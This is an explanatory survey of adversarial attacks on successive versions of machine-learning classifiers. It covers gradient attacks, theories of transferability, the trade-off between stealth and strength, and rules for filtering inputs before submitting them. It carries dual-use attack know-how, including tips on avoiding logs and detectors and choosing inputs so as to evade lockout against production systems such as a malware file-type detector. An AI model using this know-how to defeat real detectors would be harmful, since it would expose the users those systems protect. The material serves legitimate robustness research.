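# Adversarial attacks on successive AI models: how inputs that fool earlier models fare against later ones, and the trade-off between stealth and strength

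## What does it mean to attack a succession of models?

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer by altering its input. Most research on such attacks deals with one fixed model, but working systems change. When a company replaces a face-recognition network or a malware scanner with a newer version, an attacker who has studied the old versions must guess how the new one will behave. Researchers who study successive models examine how good that guess can be and what the attacker must give up to improve it.

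### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "PDF" or "Windows program" for a file. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the network labels a large collection of examples correctly. One can picture every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The classifier divides this space into regions with different labels, and the surface where the label changes is its decision boundary.

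An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model misclassifies it. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, give the usual formal version. Take a classifier $f$, an input $x$ that $f$ labels correctly, and a change $\delta$. The altered input $x' = x + \delta$ is adversarial when

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon.$$

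The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The bars stand for a distance, which for images is usually the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 16/255, common in current tests, lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to 16 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Geometrically, the attacker searches a small box around $x$ for a point across the decision boundary.

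Some researchers, including Goodfellow (2018) in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, define "adversarial example" more loosely, so that the change need not be small and the attack need not succeed. If only successful attacks counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Ignoring this fair point causes a good deal of confusion over success rates.

### Two ways to build one

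Trial and error is a slow way to find a harmful change to an image with thousands of pixels. Anyone who knows the parameters has a shortcut. Training relies on a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the model with parameters $\theta$ does worse at giving input $x$ its correct label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

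$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps the direction and throws away the size, so each pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down.

Suppose a toy classifier computes the score $2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 - 2x_4$ from four pixels and outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A cat picture with pixel values (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6) scores 0.3. To raise the loss, the attacker lowers the score by decreasing the pixels with positive weights and increasing the others. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the picture becomes (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.65), which scores −0.1, so the classifier outputs "dog". Each pixel changed by only a twentieth of the brightness range, but together the four changes lowered the score by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.4.

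With $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$, so the same $\varepsilon$ has a larger effect on an image with more pixels. For a standard 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, again with weights of average size 2, an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.01 would move the score by almost 16. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

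Neural networks are not linear, and a gradient measured at $x$ may point the wrong way by the time every pixel has moved the full distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and measures the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

If a step moves a pixel more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves it back to that limit.

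When the score is curved, several small steps can succeed where one large step fails. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the changes to two pixels, let the score be $0.15 - u_1 - 2.4u_2 + 20u_2^2$, with a positive score meaning the correct label, and let $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At the start the score falls as either pixel rises, so the one-step attack raises both by 0.1. The score drops only to 0.01 and the label stays correct, because the second pixel has gone past 0.06, where its contribution to the score is lowest. PGD with $\alpha = 0.04$ moves first to (0.04, 0.04), where the score is 0.046, and then to (0.08, 0.08), where it is 0.006. The slope for the second pixel has now reversed, so the third step takes that pixel back to 0.04. The same step pushes the first pixel to 0.12, which the projection trims to 0.1. The score is now −0.014, so the label flips, with both changes still within $\varepsilon$.

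Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from many random points inside the box and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD has since become the standard benchmark for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Unlike these methods, the Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change that works. Its confidence setting controls how strongly the model must favour the wrong label.

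### Access, source and target

Both formulas depend on the model's parameters $\theta$. An attacker who knows the parameters has white-box access, and one who can see at most the model's answers has black-box access. Goodfellow complained that papers use "black-box" for quite different situations, in which the attacker may or may not know the training method or be able to send test inputs, and may see full probabilities or only a label.

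Attackers can have white-box access to a working product. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika, a file-type detector that Gmail uses to route attachments to specialised malware scanners. Google had released Magika as open source, and the production system ran on the same parameters. The researchers could make Magika mistake a malicious file's type in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of the file.

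An attacker who doesn't have the parameters of the target model (the one under attack) has two options. A query attack sends trial inputs to the target and adjusts them based on its outputs. A transfer attack builds the adversarial example on a different model that the attacker can inspect, called the source model or surrogate, and then submits it to the target. This works because adversarial examples built on one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability. The example $x'$ transfers when a decision boundary of the target also runs between $x$ and $x'$.

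In a succession, the old versions are the source models and the newest is the target. The attacker has better source models than in an ordinary transfer attack, because they are related to the target and often share its training data.

Battista Biggio and colleagues published gradient-based attacks on classifiers in 2013. Late that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial examples" and reported that such inputs also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96% and 89% of their adversarial inputs after 800 queries to each. Many better transfer attacks followed, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) review more than a hundred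 in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Researchers still disagree about how serious the threat is. Katzir and Elovici argued in 2021 that it had been exaggerated, because real attackers cannot risk failures. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from large-scale experiments, finding that earlier work had severely underestimated transfer attacks, especially against defended models. Both could be right, since an attack may succeed often on average and still be unreliable on any single input.

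### How one model follows another

An owner may replace a model because someone has broken into a server and copied it. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) studies this case. It assumes an attacker who holds the parameters of every version stolen so far, can send the new version a limited number of queries, and has some data resembling the original training set (a tenth of it, in the experiments). *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who also has every stolen version but knows nothing about the replacement. The owner usually cannot start again with fresh data. Shan and colleagues note that one collection of about 10,000 skin-lesion images took 20 years to assemble. The replacement therefore tends to learn from the same examples as the stolen model, unless the owner deliberately adds something.

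The cheapest way for an owner to produce a new version of a neural network is to retrain it from new random starting values for its parameters. The finished network will differ even if the data, design and training procedure stay the same. Katzir and Elovici used this kind of retraining to define the best-informed attacker who still counts as black-box, one who knows everything about the target except its parameter values. Ding and colleagues consider such retraining a weak form of replacement because networks trained on identical data tend to end up alike and share their weaknesses.

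In **gradual updating**, the owner keeps the model and continues training it as new data arrive. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, studied image classifiers that learn new categories in stages, for instance ten at a time up to a hundred. The attacker has the parameters from an earlier stage, knows which categories each stage added, and targets the final model. Because the final model was trained from those earlier parameters, the two are more closely related than models from separate training runs. The extreme case is snapshots of a single run, taken after successive passes through the training data. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) measured transfer between neighbouring snapshots and found values above 0.93 on both of its scales, where 1 would mean that the examples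 worked as well on the target as on the source.

A real product can mix all three, for example by retraining from scratch after a leak and then updating monthly.

### Two success rates

An attack success rate is a fraction, and published rates differ in what they put at the bottom. Write $f_S$ for the source model, $f_T$ for the target, and $y$ for the correct label of each crafted input $x'$. One rate counts every crafted input:

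$$R_{\text{all}} = \frac{\text{number with } f_T(x') \neq y}{\text{number crafted}}$$

The other counts only the inputs that had already fooled the source:

$$R_{\text{fooled}} = \frac{\text{number with } f_S(x') \neq y \text{ and } f_T(x') \neq y}{\text{number with } f_S(x') \neq y}$$

For example, an attacker with a tight budget might alter 1,000 photographs that both models label correctly. Only 200 of the altered photographs fool the source. Of those 200, 120 also fool the target, as do 30 of the other 800. For this one attack, $R_{\text{all}}$ is 150 out of 1,000, or 15%, while $R_{\text{fooled}}$ is 120 out of 200, or 60%. If the attacker submits all 1,000 photographs to the target, 150 succeed and 850 fail. If the attacker submits only the 200 that fooled the source, 120 succeed and 80 fail. The two rates converge as the attack fools the source more often, because fewer photographs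 are excluded from $R_{\text{fooled}}$.

In research on successive model versions, directional transferability is $R_{\text{fooled}}$ with one specific earlier version as the source. Compound transferability is the rate at which inputs built with access to all the earlier versions fool a later one. A cautious attacker submits an input only if it has fooled every earlier version, so the success rate is calculated over even fewer inputs.

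Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, reported success rates both for inputs that had fooled the source model and for all inputs, which few papers do. They crafted inputs from 1,000 images and tested them on pairs of large image classifiers. Between two networks that differed only in their random initialization and the order of their training examples, the one-step attack succeeded with 56% of the inputs that had fooled the source and 52% of all inputs. For an iterated attack that pushed each image towards its least likely label, the figures were 13% and 32%. The filtered rate was probably lower for the iterated attack because the unfiltered count includes images the target mislabels without any attack, and a standard network of this type mislabels about 22% of clean images. Kim and Lee avoid this problem by counting only inputs whose clean versions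 the target labels correctly.

### Strength and stealth

The strength of an adversarial example is how likely it is to fool a model it was not built on. Success against the source model is a poor guide to this. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a plain iterated attack fooled the source network with 99.6% of its images, while a one-step attack did so with only 49.2%. On a network of a different design, the iterated attack succeeded with only 36.5% and the one-step attack with 54.6%. Newer iterated methods have largely overcome this weakness, and one of them fooled the source network with 100% of its images and the other network with 84.7%.

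Visual stealth is how hard it is for a person to see that an input has been altered. It trades off against strength because a larger budget $\varepsilon$ makes misclassification more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to detect, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes for the one-step attack. In earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues, inputs made to fool one small digit-reading network also fooled a second network 26.2% of the time. Increasing the average change per pixel from about 0.06 to 0.1 of the brightness range raised that rate to 98%. The budget only roughly measures what people notice, and current work plots success against several measures of visibility at once. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026), for example, uses eight. The Pareto frontier is the set of attacks that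 cannot be made stealthier without becoming weaker, or stronger without becoming easier to see.

Detection stealth is how well an attack avoids being revealed by filters, logs or its own failed attempts. It can differ from visual stealth. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tested query attacks for both kinds of stealth and found one, SimBA-DCT, whose changes people had trouble seeing but which left a pattern in the image's frequencies. A simple automatic detector caught nearly half of its images without a false alarm. Visual stealth hardly applies to malware, since nobody inspects a file's bytes by eye. Nasr and colleagues count altered bytes as a measure of how difficult the attack is, and don't claim that altering fewer bytes is less conspicuous.

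An attacker may need strength and both kinds of stealth together. A strong attack with obvious noise fails once a human moderator looks at the picture, and an invisible one that needs fifty attempts leaves fifty entries in a log. A stronger input needs fewer tries, so it leaves fewer entries, but it tends to be more visible. Katzir and Elovici give the example of a person who wants to pass an airport's face-recognition system undetected and can rehearse only against a substitute. That person has one attempt, so a disguise with an 80% chance of working is useless because it leaves a one-in-five risk of being caught.

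## Why does an input that fools one model often fool the next?

An adversarial example that fools the source model lies across one of that model's decision boundaries from the original input. Katzir and Elovici prove that it also fools the target model exactly when one of the target's boundaries runs between the same two points. This follows because an input can change its label only by crossing a boundary. The question is then why two separately trained models should both have a boundary in the same narrow gap.

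Suppose the old model is the toy cat-and-dog classifier, with the score $2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 - 2x_4$, and retraining changes the score to $1.8x_1 - 1.2x_2 + 2.5x_3 - 1.5x_4$. The original cat picture now scores 0.27 and the altered one −0.08, so the new version also labels the altered picture "dog". If retraining had instead produced $x_1 + 3x_2 - x_3 - 2x_4$, the original would score 0.2 and the altered picture 0.25. This version would also label the original correctly, but the attacker's change would move the picture further onto the "cat" side of the boundary.

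### What shapes a boundary

Katzir and Elovici attribute the position of a model's decision boundary to "data, algorithm, and luck". The algorithm determines the boundary's general shape. A linear model has one flat plane, a decision tree divides the space into boxes, and a neural network can fold its boundary in complicated ways. The training data determine where the boundary lies in regions that contain examples. But images have so many dimensions that most of the space contains no examples. There the training signal is too weak to change the network's random starting values much, so the boundary stays roughly where those values put it.

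A successor with the same design and training data differs from its predecessor only through chance, such as in the starting values and the order of the data. Ding and colleagues note that changing either of these still produces exactly the same linear support vector machine (SVM), a model that puts a flat boundary midway between the nearest points of the two classes. Neural networks do vary, but perhaps less than one would expect. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They then built perturbations that each pushed 20 images of one class towards another chosen class. These perturbations worked about as often, or slightly less often, on copies that were not used to build them as on the copies that were. Chance can still determine whether a single input transfers, as Katzir and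 Elovici found when they tried to predict transfer.

A change of design matters more. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the plain iterated attack fooled a second convolutional network with 36.5% of its images, but fooled a vision transformer, which is built on quite different principles, with only 7.5%.

### Overlapping regions

Ding and colleagues extend the argument from one input to all of them. Suppose the attacker wants inputs of class − to receive the label +. The attackable region $A_i$ of version $f_i$ is the set of inputs whose correct label $y(x)$ is − but that $f_i$ labels +:

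$$A_i = \{x : y(x) = - \ \text{and}\ f_i(x) = +\}.$$

The definition has no perturbation budget, so the region includes every attack that even an unlimited attacker could find. Ding and colleagues worked it out for linear SVMs in two dimensions, on a task that no straight line can solve perfectly. Every version then makes mistakes somewhere, and versions with different lines can make them in different places. If $|A|$ stands for the area of a region $A$, directional transferability is the overlap of two regions divided by the first:

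$$T_{1 \to 2} = \frac{|A_1 \cap A_2|}{|A_1|}.$$

Compound transferability, $C_i$, replaces the first region with the union of all the earlier ones, $U_i = A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_{i-1}$:

$$C_i = \frac{|A_i \cap U_i|}{|U_i|}.$$

Suppose the first version's region has area 10, the second's has area 20, and the two overlap by 5. Directional transferability from the first to the second is 5/10, or 50%. From the second to the first, it is 5/20, or 25%.

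A third version might have a region that overlaps each of the old ones in an area of 6, including an area of 4 that all three share. Its directional rates would be 60% from the first version and 30% from the second. The union of the old regions has area 10 + 20 − 5 = 25, of which the new region covers 6 + 6 − 4 = 8, so compound transferability is 32%. That is below the 60% from the first version alone because the formula counts every point that fools either old version, including points that are unlikely to fool the new one. A cautious attacker would use only the area of 5 that fools both old versions, and would succeed on 4/5 of it, or 80%.

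The two directions differ even though the overlap is the same, because the overlap is divided by regions of different size. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\frac{T_{1 \to 2}}{T_{2 \to 1}} = \frac{|A_2|}{|A_1|},$$

so attacks transfer more readily from the model with the smaller region.

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) argued that similar boundaries could not be a sufficient explanation, because similarity is symmetric but attacks succeeded more often in one direction than the other. They tested pairs of image classifiers on photographs that all the classifiers labelled correctly. An iterated attack built on a DenseNet fooled a VGG network with 58.7% of its images, while the reverse attack succeeded with only 15.9%. The overlap formula weakens their objection, because two models can share one overlap and still have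 different rates. Katzir and Elovici reply that whether an input transfers depends only on the boundaries around its own two points, and that similarity between whole models just improves the odds.

Region size is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. If these figures were overlap ratios, the VGG network's region would have to be 3.7 times as large as the DenseNet's. Real attacks also follow the source model's gradient to particular points instead of sampling a region evenly, and a different source leads to different points.

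### Aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what happens when an attacker follows the wrong model's gradient. They treat the target's loss $\ell_T$ as a straight slope near $x$ and measure the budget $\varepsilon$ as ordinary Euclidean distance. The best attack on the source moves a distance $\varepsilon$ along the source's gradient. It raises the target's loss by about

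$$\Delta \ell_T \approx \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x \ell_T\|_2 \, \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients point the same way, $\cos\theta$ is 1 and the attack does as much damage as a white-box attack. In the toy example, $\cos\theta$ is 0.99 between the old classifier and the successor that it fooled, and exactly 0 for the successor that resisted.

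The formula also shows another source of asymmetry. The angle between the gradients is the same whichever model is the target, but the gradient length depends only on the target, so equally well-aimed attacks are more effective against a model with a steeper loss.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s and on Android malware detectors, using separate training data for the source and target models. The more closely the two models' gradients aligned, the closer a transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. Source models trained on only a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it. The theory's weakness is its assumption of a straight slope, which holds best for small changes and gently curved models.

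### Smooth loss surfaces

An attack changes an input to raise the source model's loss, but the target model's loss will differ in its details. If the source's loss is high only in a narrow region around the input, a slight difference between the models can leave the input with a low loss on the target. The input is more likely to fool the target if the source's loss stays high over a broad region. Wu and colleagues found that local roughness in the source's loss harmed transfer, and that averaging the gradient over nearby points improved it.

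*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compared gradient-based attacks by how much the loss varied around their adversarial examples. The rank correlation between this variation and transfer was −0.92 on one source network and −1 on another, so attacks whose examples had a flatter loss around them almost always transferred better. The comparison covered only a handful of attacks, which differ in more than flatness, so it can't show that flatness caused the better transfer.

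Finding a flat region of the source model's loss surface does little to help an attack transfer if the target's loss surface is very different. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) proved an upper bound on an attack's expected failure on the target. The bound adds the attack's failure on the source models, a penalty for sharpness, and a penalty for the difference between the source and target models. They argue that most earlier attacks controlled only one or two of these terms.

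Increasing smoothness can also reduce alignment. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied sources that had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Training with a small perturbation budget made a model a better source, but training with a large one made it worse. More of this training kept smoothing the loss but also turned the gradients away from those of ordinary models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the altered training images cause this because they lie outside the normal range of the data. Their result partly contradicts the advice of Demontis and colleagues that smoother, simpler models make better sources on average.

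### Features learned from shared data

The best-known explanation for why two models come to have similar gradients and loss surfaces is that they learn the same fragile patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that images contain "non-robust features", faint patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same features, so an attack that reverses them will fool any model that has learned them.

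The main experiment added small perturbations to each training image so that a classifier mistook it for another class, always the same one for a given original class, and then gave the image that wrong label. To a person, the resulting images look simply mislabelled. A new network trained on them still labelled 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly in a ten-class task, where guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore have carried real information about the classes. Among five network designs, those that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the original classifier's adversarial examples.

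Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute that such patterns are generally useful. They trained networks on similar collections with four methods, including three that use no labels (one example is learning to fill in hidden parts of an image). With the least favourable method, non-robust features gave only 31% of the accuracy that raw images gave, compared with 79% for robust features. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a learning method.

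Two later papers investigate whether the cause is how a network stores what it has learned. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, but the directions that represent the features then overlap. Suppose the direction for "wheel" overlaps by 0.05 with the direction for each of 100 unrelated features. Raising the activation of each unrelated feature by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the network's reading for "wheel", even though the image contains nothing like a wheel. Ordinary images rarely activate so many features at once, but an attacker can make an image that does.

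In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues link transfer to how networks arrange overlapping features. They trained small networks from different random starts on artificial data. When the inputs were unrelated to each other, each network arranged its features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the inputs in pairs raised the rate to 33%. When neighbouring classes tended to appear together across the whole data set, the networks all settled on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. When every class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Real image classifiers trained from different random starts also had similar patterns of overlap between classes, but the transfer figures come from the artificial task.

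Researchers differ on how much superposition explains. Stevinson and colleagues say that it is enough to cause adversarial examples but that other causes may exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that it is the main cause. In small artificial models, they showed that changing either superposition or vulnerability changed the other. In a real image network, they could test only whether changing vulnerability changed superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly.

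Gupta and colleagues proved that if two networks compute the same function through different internal representations, every attack on the input transfers perfectly, while an attack on the internal representation generally does not. Input attacks can therefore transfer even when internal representations differ. But the proof assumes that the two functions are identical, so it does not explain why separately trained networks would respond the same way to altered inputs.

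These accounts lead to different expectations about a new version. If the fragile patterns lie in the data, any successor trained on the same data should inherit them. If they come from the learning method, changing the method should remove many of them even when the data stay the same. If crowded storage is the cause, a successor with more room for its features might share fewer of its predecessor's weaknesses.

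### Disagreements in the newest evidence

Recent papers differ on how well attacks transfer from adversarially trained models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks built on these models transferred consistently better than attacks built on ordinary ones. The paper's explanation is that adversarially trained models rely on meaningful parts of the image, which other models use too, whereas ordinary models focus on small details peculiar to themselves. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found strong transfer only when both models had undergone adversarial training. The two models in such a pair were sensitive to changes in similar parts of the image, even when their designs differed, while similarity was near zero for all other pairs. Among the adversarially trained models, plain PGD did about as well as an attack designed to transfer.

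Both papers report that adversarially trained models share weaknesses with each other, which should worry an owner who replaces one such model with another. Their findings differ on whether attacks built on these models also fool ordinarily trained ones. The strength of the adversarial training may explain part of this disagreement, given what Zhang and colleagues found about small and large budgets.

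The answer may also depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended mainly on how the source and target detectors were related. Sharing an underlying network mattered more for one attack, while sharing pretraining and training data mattered more for another, a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the attacker chose an unsuitable source, and a detector that resists attacks built on an unrelated model could still be fooled by attacks built on its predecessor.

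## How do attackers choose inputs, and how much does the choice help?

An attacker who has made a thousand adversarial examples can test them all privately on older versions of a model and send only those that did well to the new model. Its owner never sees the rejected inputs or any record of the testing. However, a strict selection rule may reject most of the candidates.

### From submitting everything to submitting almost nothing

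The least selective attackers submit every candidate input. In their 2016 experiments, Kurakin and colleagues assumed that such attackers want as many misclassified images as possible and don't mind failures. They contrasted this with "prefiltering", in which the attacker sends the target only inputs that the source model already misclassifies. The rate $R_{\text{fooled}}$ measures how well prefiltering works.

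An attacker who holds several earlier versions can choose how strictly to test an input before submitting it. The attacker could submit any input that fooled at least one of them. This is looser than requiring success on one particular version, because any input that fools that version also passes. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) uses an intermediate threshold. The attack rewords a sentence, for instance by changing "Poor stability" to "inadequate stability" in a text about bankruptcy risk, and keeps the new wording if at least half of several source models of different designs get it wrong.

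The cautious attacker described by Ding and colleagues follows the strictest rule, submitting only inputs that have fooled every earlier version. The reasoning behind this rule appears earlier in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), which recommended building attacks on several source models because an input that fools all of them is more likely to fool others.

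Sometimes no candidate passes a fixed threshold. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the attacker instead rank the candidates and send the best $k$. They rank by expected transferability, an input's chance of fooling a model drawn at random from all the models that fit what the attacker knows about the target. To estimate it, the attacker builds the input on one source model and counts how many other source models it fools. They report that ranking raised the success rate from about 20%, roughly the rate for a random choice, to near the best possible. The estimate is coarse when there are few models to test on. Ten models allow only eleven scores, so an attacker choosing the best hundred of several thousand candidates will face many ties.

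How much choice attackers have depends on their aim. Levy and colleagues compare a malware author, who can pick whichever of many malicious programs is easiest to disguise, with someone who wants to falsify one patient's medical scan. The second attacker can't substitute an easier scan, but can make several perturbations of it and choose among them.

### Why an earlier success is good news

Selection works because inputs differ in how easily they fool models. Suppose that 80 out of 100 inputs are weak, with a 5% chance of fooling any given model, and the other 20 are strong, with an 80% chance. If the attacker submits all 100 to the next model, about 20 succeed. If the attacker first tries them on an old model, about 4 weak inputs and 16 strong ones fool it. Submitting only those 20 to the next model would produce about 0.05 × 4 + 0.8 × 16 = 13 successes, a rate of 65%. The rate rises because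 strong inputs now make up about 80% of those submitted instead of 20%, although no individual input has become stronger.

In general, let $p$ be an input's own chance of fooling a model, which is what Levy and colleagues call its expected transferability. Assume that, for an input with a given $p$, success on one model is independent of success on another. The chance that an input fools the next model, given that it has fooled $k$ earlier ones, is then

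$$P(\text{fools next} \mid \text{fooled } k) = \frac{E[p^{k+1}]}{E[p^{k}]},$$

where $E$ is the average over all candidates. For one earlier success this becomes

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = E[p] + \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{E[p]}.$$

The second term is the gain from selection. It depends on the variance of $p$, so an attacker whose inputs all had the same $p$ would gain nothing by filtering them.

For a fuller illustration, let $p$ follow a Beta(0.5, 2) distribution. This is a convenient curve, not one fitted to data. Under it, half of the inputs have less than a 12% chance of fooling a model, while about one in nine has a better than even chance. The average is 0.5/2.5 = 0.20. Each success adds 1 to the first parameter, so after $k$ successes the average chance among the surviving inputs is

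$$\frac{0.5 + k}{2.5 + k}.$$

This gives a success rate of 43% after one success, 56% after two and 64% after three. The share of inputs that survive falls from 20% after one model to 8.6% after two and about 5% after three. The first test adds 23 percentage points to the success rate, while the third adds only 8.

The same distribution allows a comparison of all the rules. The table assumes 1,000 candidates and an attacker who holds three earlier versions.

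| Rule | Inputs submitted | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit everything | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Fooled at least one of the three | 390 | 145 | 37% |
| Fooled one particular version | 200 | 86 | 43% |
| Fooled at least two of the three | 162 | 82 | 51% |
| Fooled all three | 48 | 30 | 64% |

Tightening the rule cuts the successes from 200 to 30 and the failures from 800 to fewer than 20. A spammer, who loses little when a message is blocked, should submit everything. An attacker who will be locked out after the first failure should use the strictest rule that leaves at least one input to send.

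### Evidence that inputs differ

The illustration assumes that some inputs are much easier to turn into successful attacks than others. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, using ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They took the 19,025 validation images that seven networks all labelled correctly and attacked each with three methods, including PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Each of the seven networks can be paired as a source with six different targets, so an image could transfer up to 42 times.

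Averaged over the three attacks, many images transferred between 10 and 20 times, but 585 transferred fewer than 5 times and 1,743 (9% of the images) transferred more than 25 times. If all images had been equally easy, chance alone would have put far fewer than 1% of them above 25. The counts overstate how well a real attacker would do, because the researchers checked the other six networks at every step of the attack and kept whatever worked. A real attacker could not check the target this way. These checks affect the overall level of success more than the differences between images.

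About half of the images were so fragile that ordinary noise or a change of contrast, within the same perturbation budget, made at least one network mislabel them. Adversarial examples made from these images transferred far more often than those made from the rest. Ozbulak and colleagues also found that the images that transferred most often had a mild tendency to need the smallest perturbations. An attacker who can choose the image may therefore gain some strength without giving up visual stealth.

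The choice of images can also distort research. When Ozbulak and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 images at random, the transfer rate for a given pair of networks differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between draws. If two papers report slightly different success rates, the difference may be due to the images they used.

### When an earlier success means little

The Beta calculation assumes that the old models are an independent test of an input, which is not true if the attacker optimised the input to fool them. If an attack succeeds on the source model nearly every time, nearly all its inputs pass the filter, however likely they are to fool other models, so the filter can't separate strong inputs from weak ones.

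The 2016 figures from Kurakin and colleagues show this after a correction for the roughly 22% of images that the networks mislabel without any attack. The one-step attack had an unfiltered rate of 52%. If the images already mislabelled stay that way, the attack fooled the target on about (52 − 22)/(100 − 22) = 38% of the images that the target would otherwise have labelled correctly. The table applies the same rough correction to all three attacks, for the two networks that differed only through chance. The last column gives the uncorrected published rate.

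| Attack | Fooled the source | Fooled the target, no filter | Fooled the target, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 55% | 38% | 56% |
| Iterated, away from the correct label | 72% | 37% | 46% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely label | about 100% | 13% | 13% |

Prefiltering added about 18 points to the one-step attack, which failed on the source almost half the time, so the filter had many images to reject. It added about 9 points to the first iterated attack. The second iterated attack fooled the source with almost every image, and prefiltering added nothing. The correction is approximate, since the target may mislabel some images in the last column anyway, but the pattern fits the theory.

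A pass-or-fail test also doesn't measure how thoroughly an input fooled the source. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the allowed change from 8 to 16 brightness steps, the number of inputs that fooled the source rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target rose by more than 20%. The source test therefore hardly distinguished the weaker inputs from the stronger ones.

An attacker can make the test informative again by building the input on some models and testing it on others, as Levy and colleagues do. In a succession of models, the attacker has to hold back one or more old versions for testing, which leaves fewer on which to build the attack.

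If three old versions are nearly identical, an input that fools one will fool all three, so the second and third successes add almost no information. In the Beta illustration, the chance of fooling the next model would then stay close to 0.43 instead of rising to 0.64.

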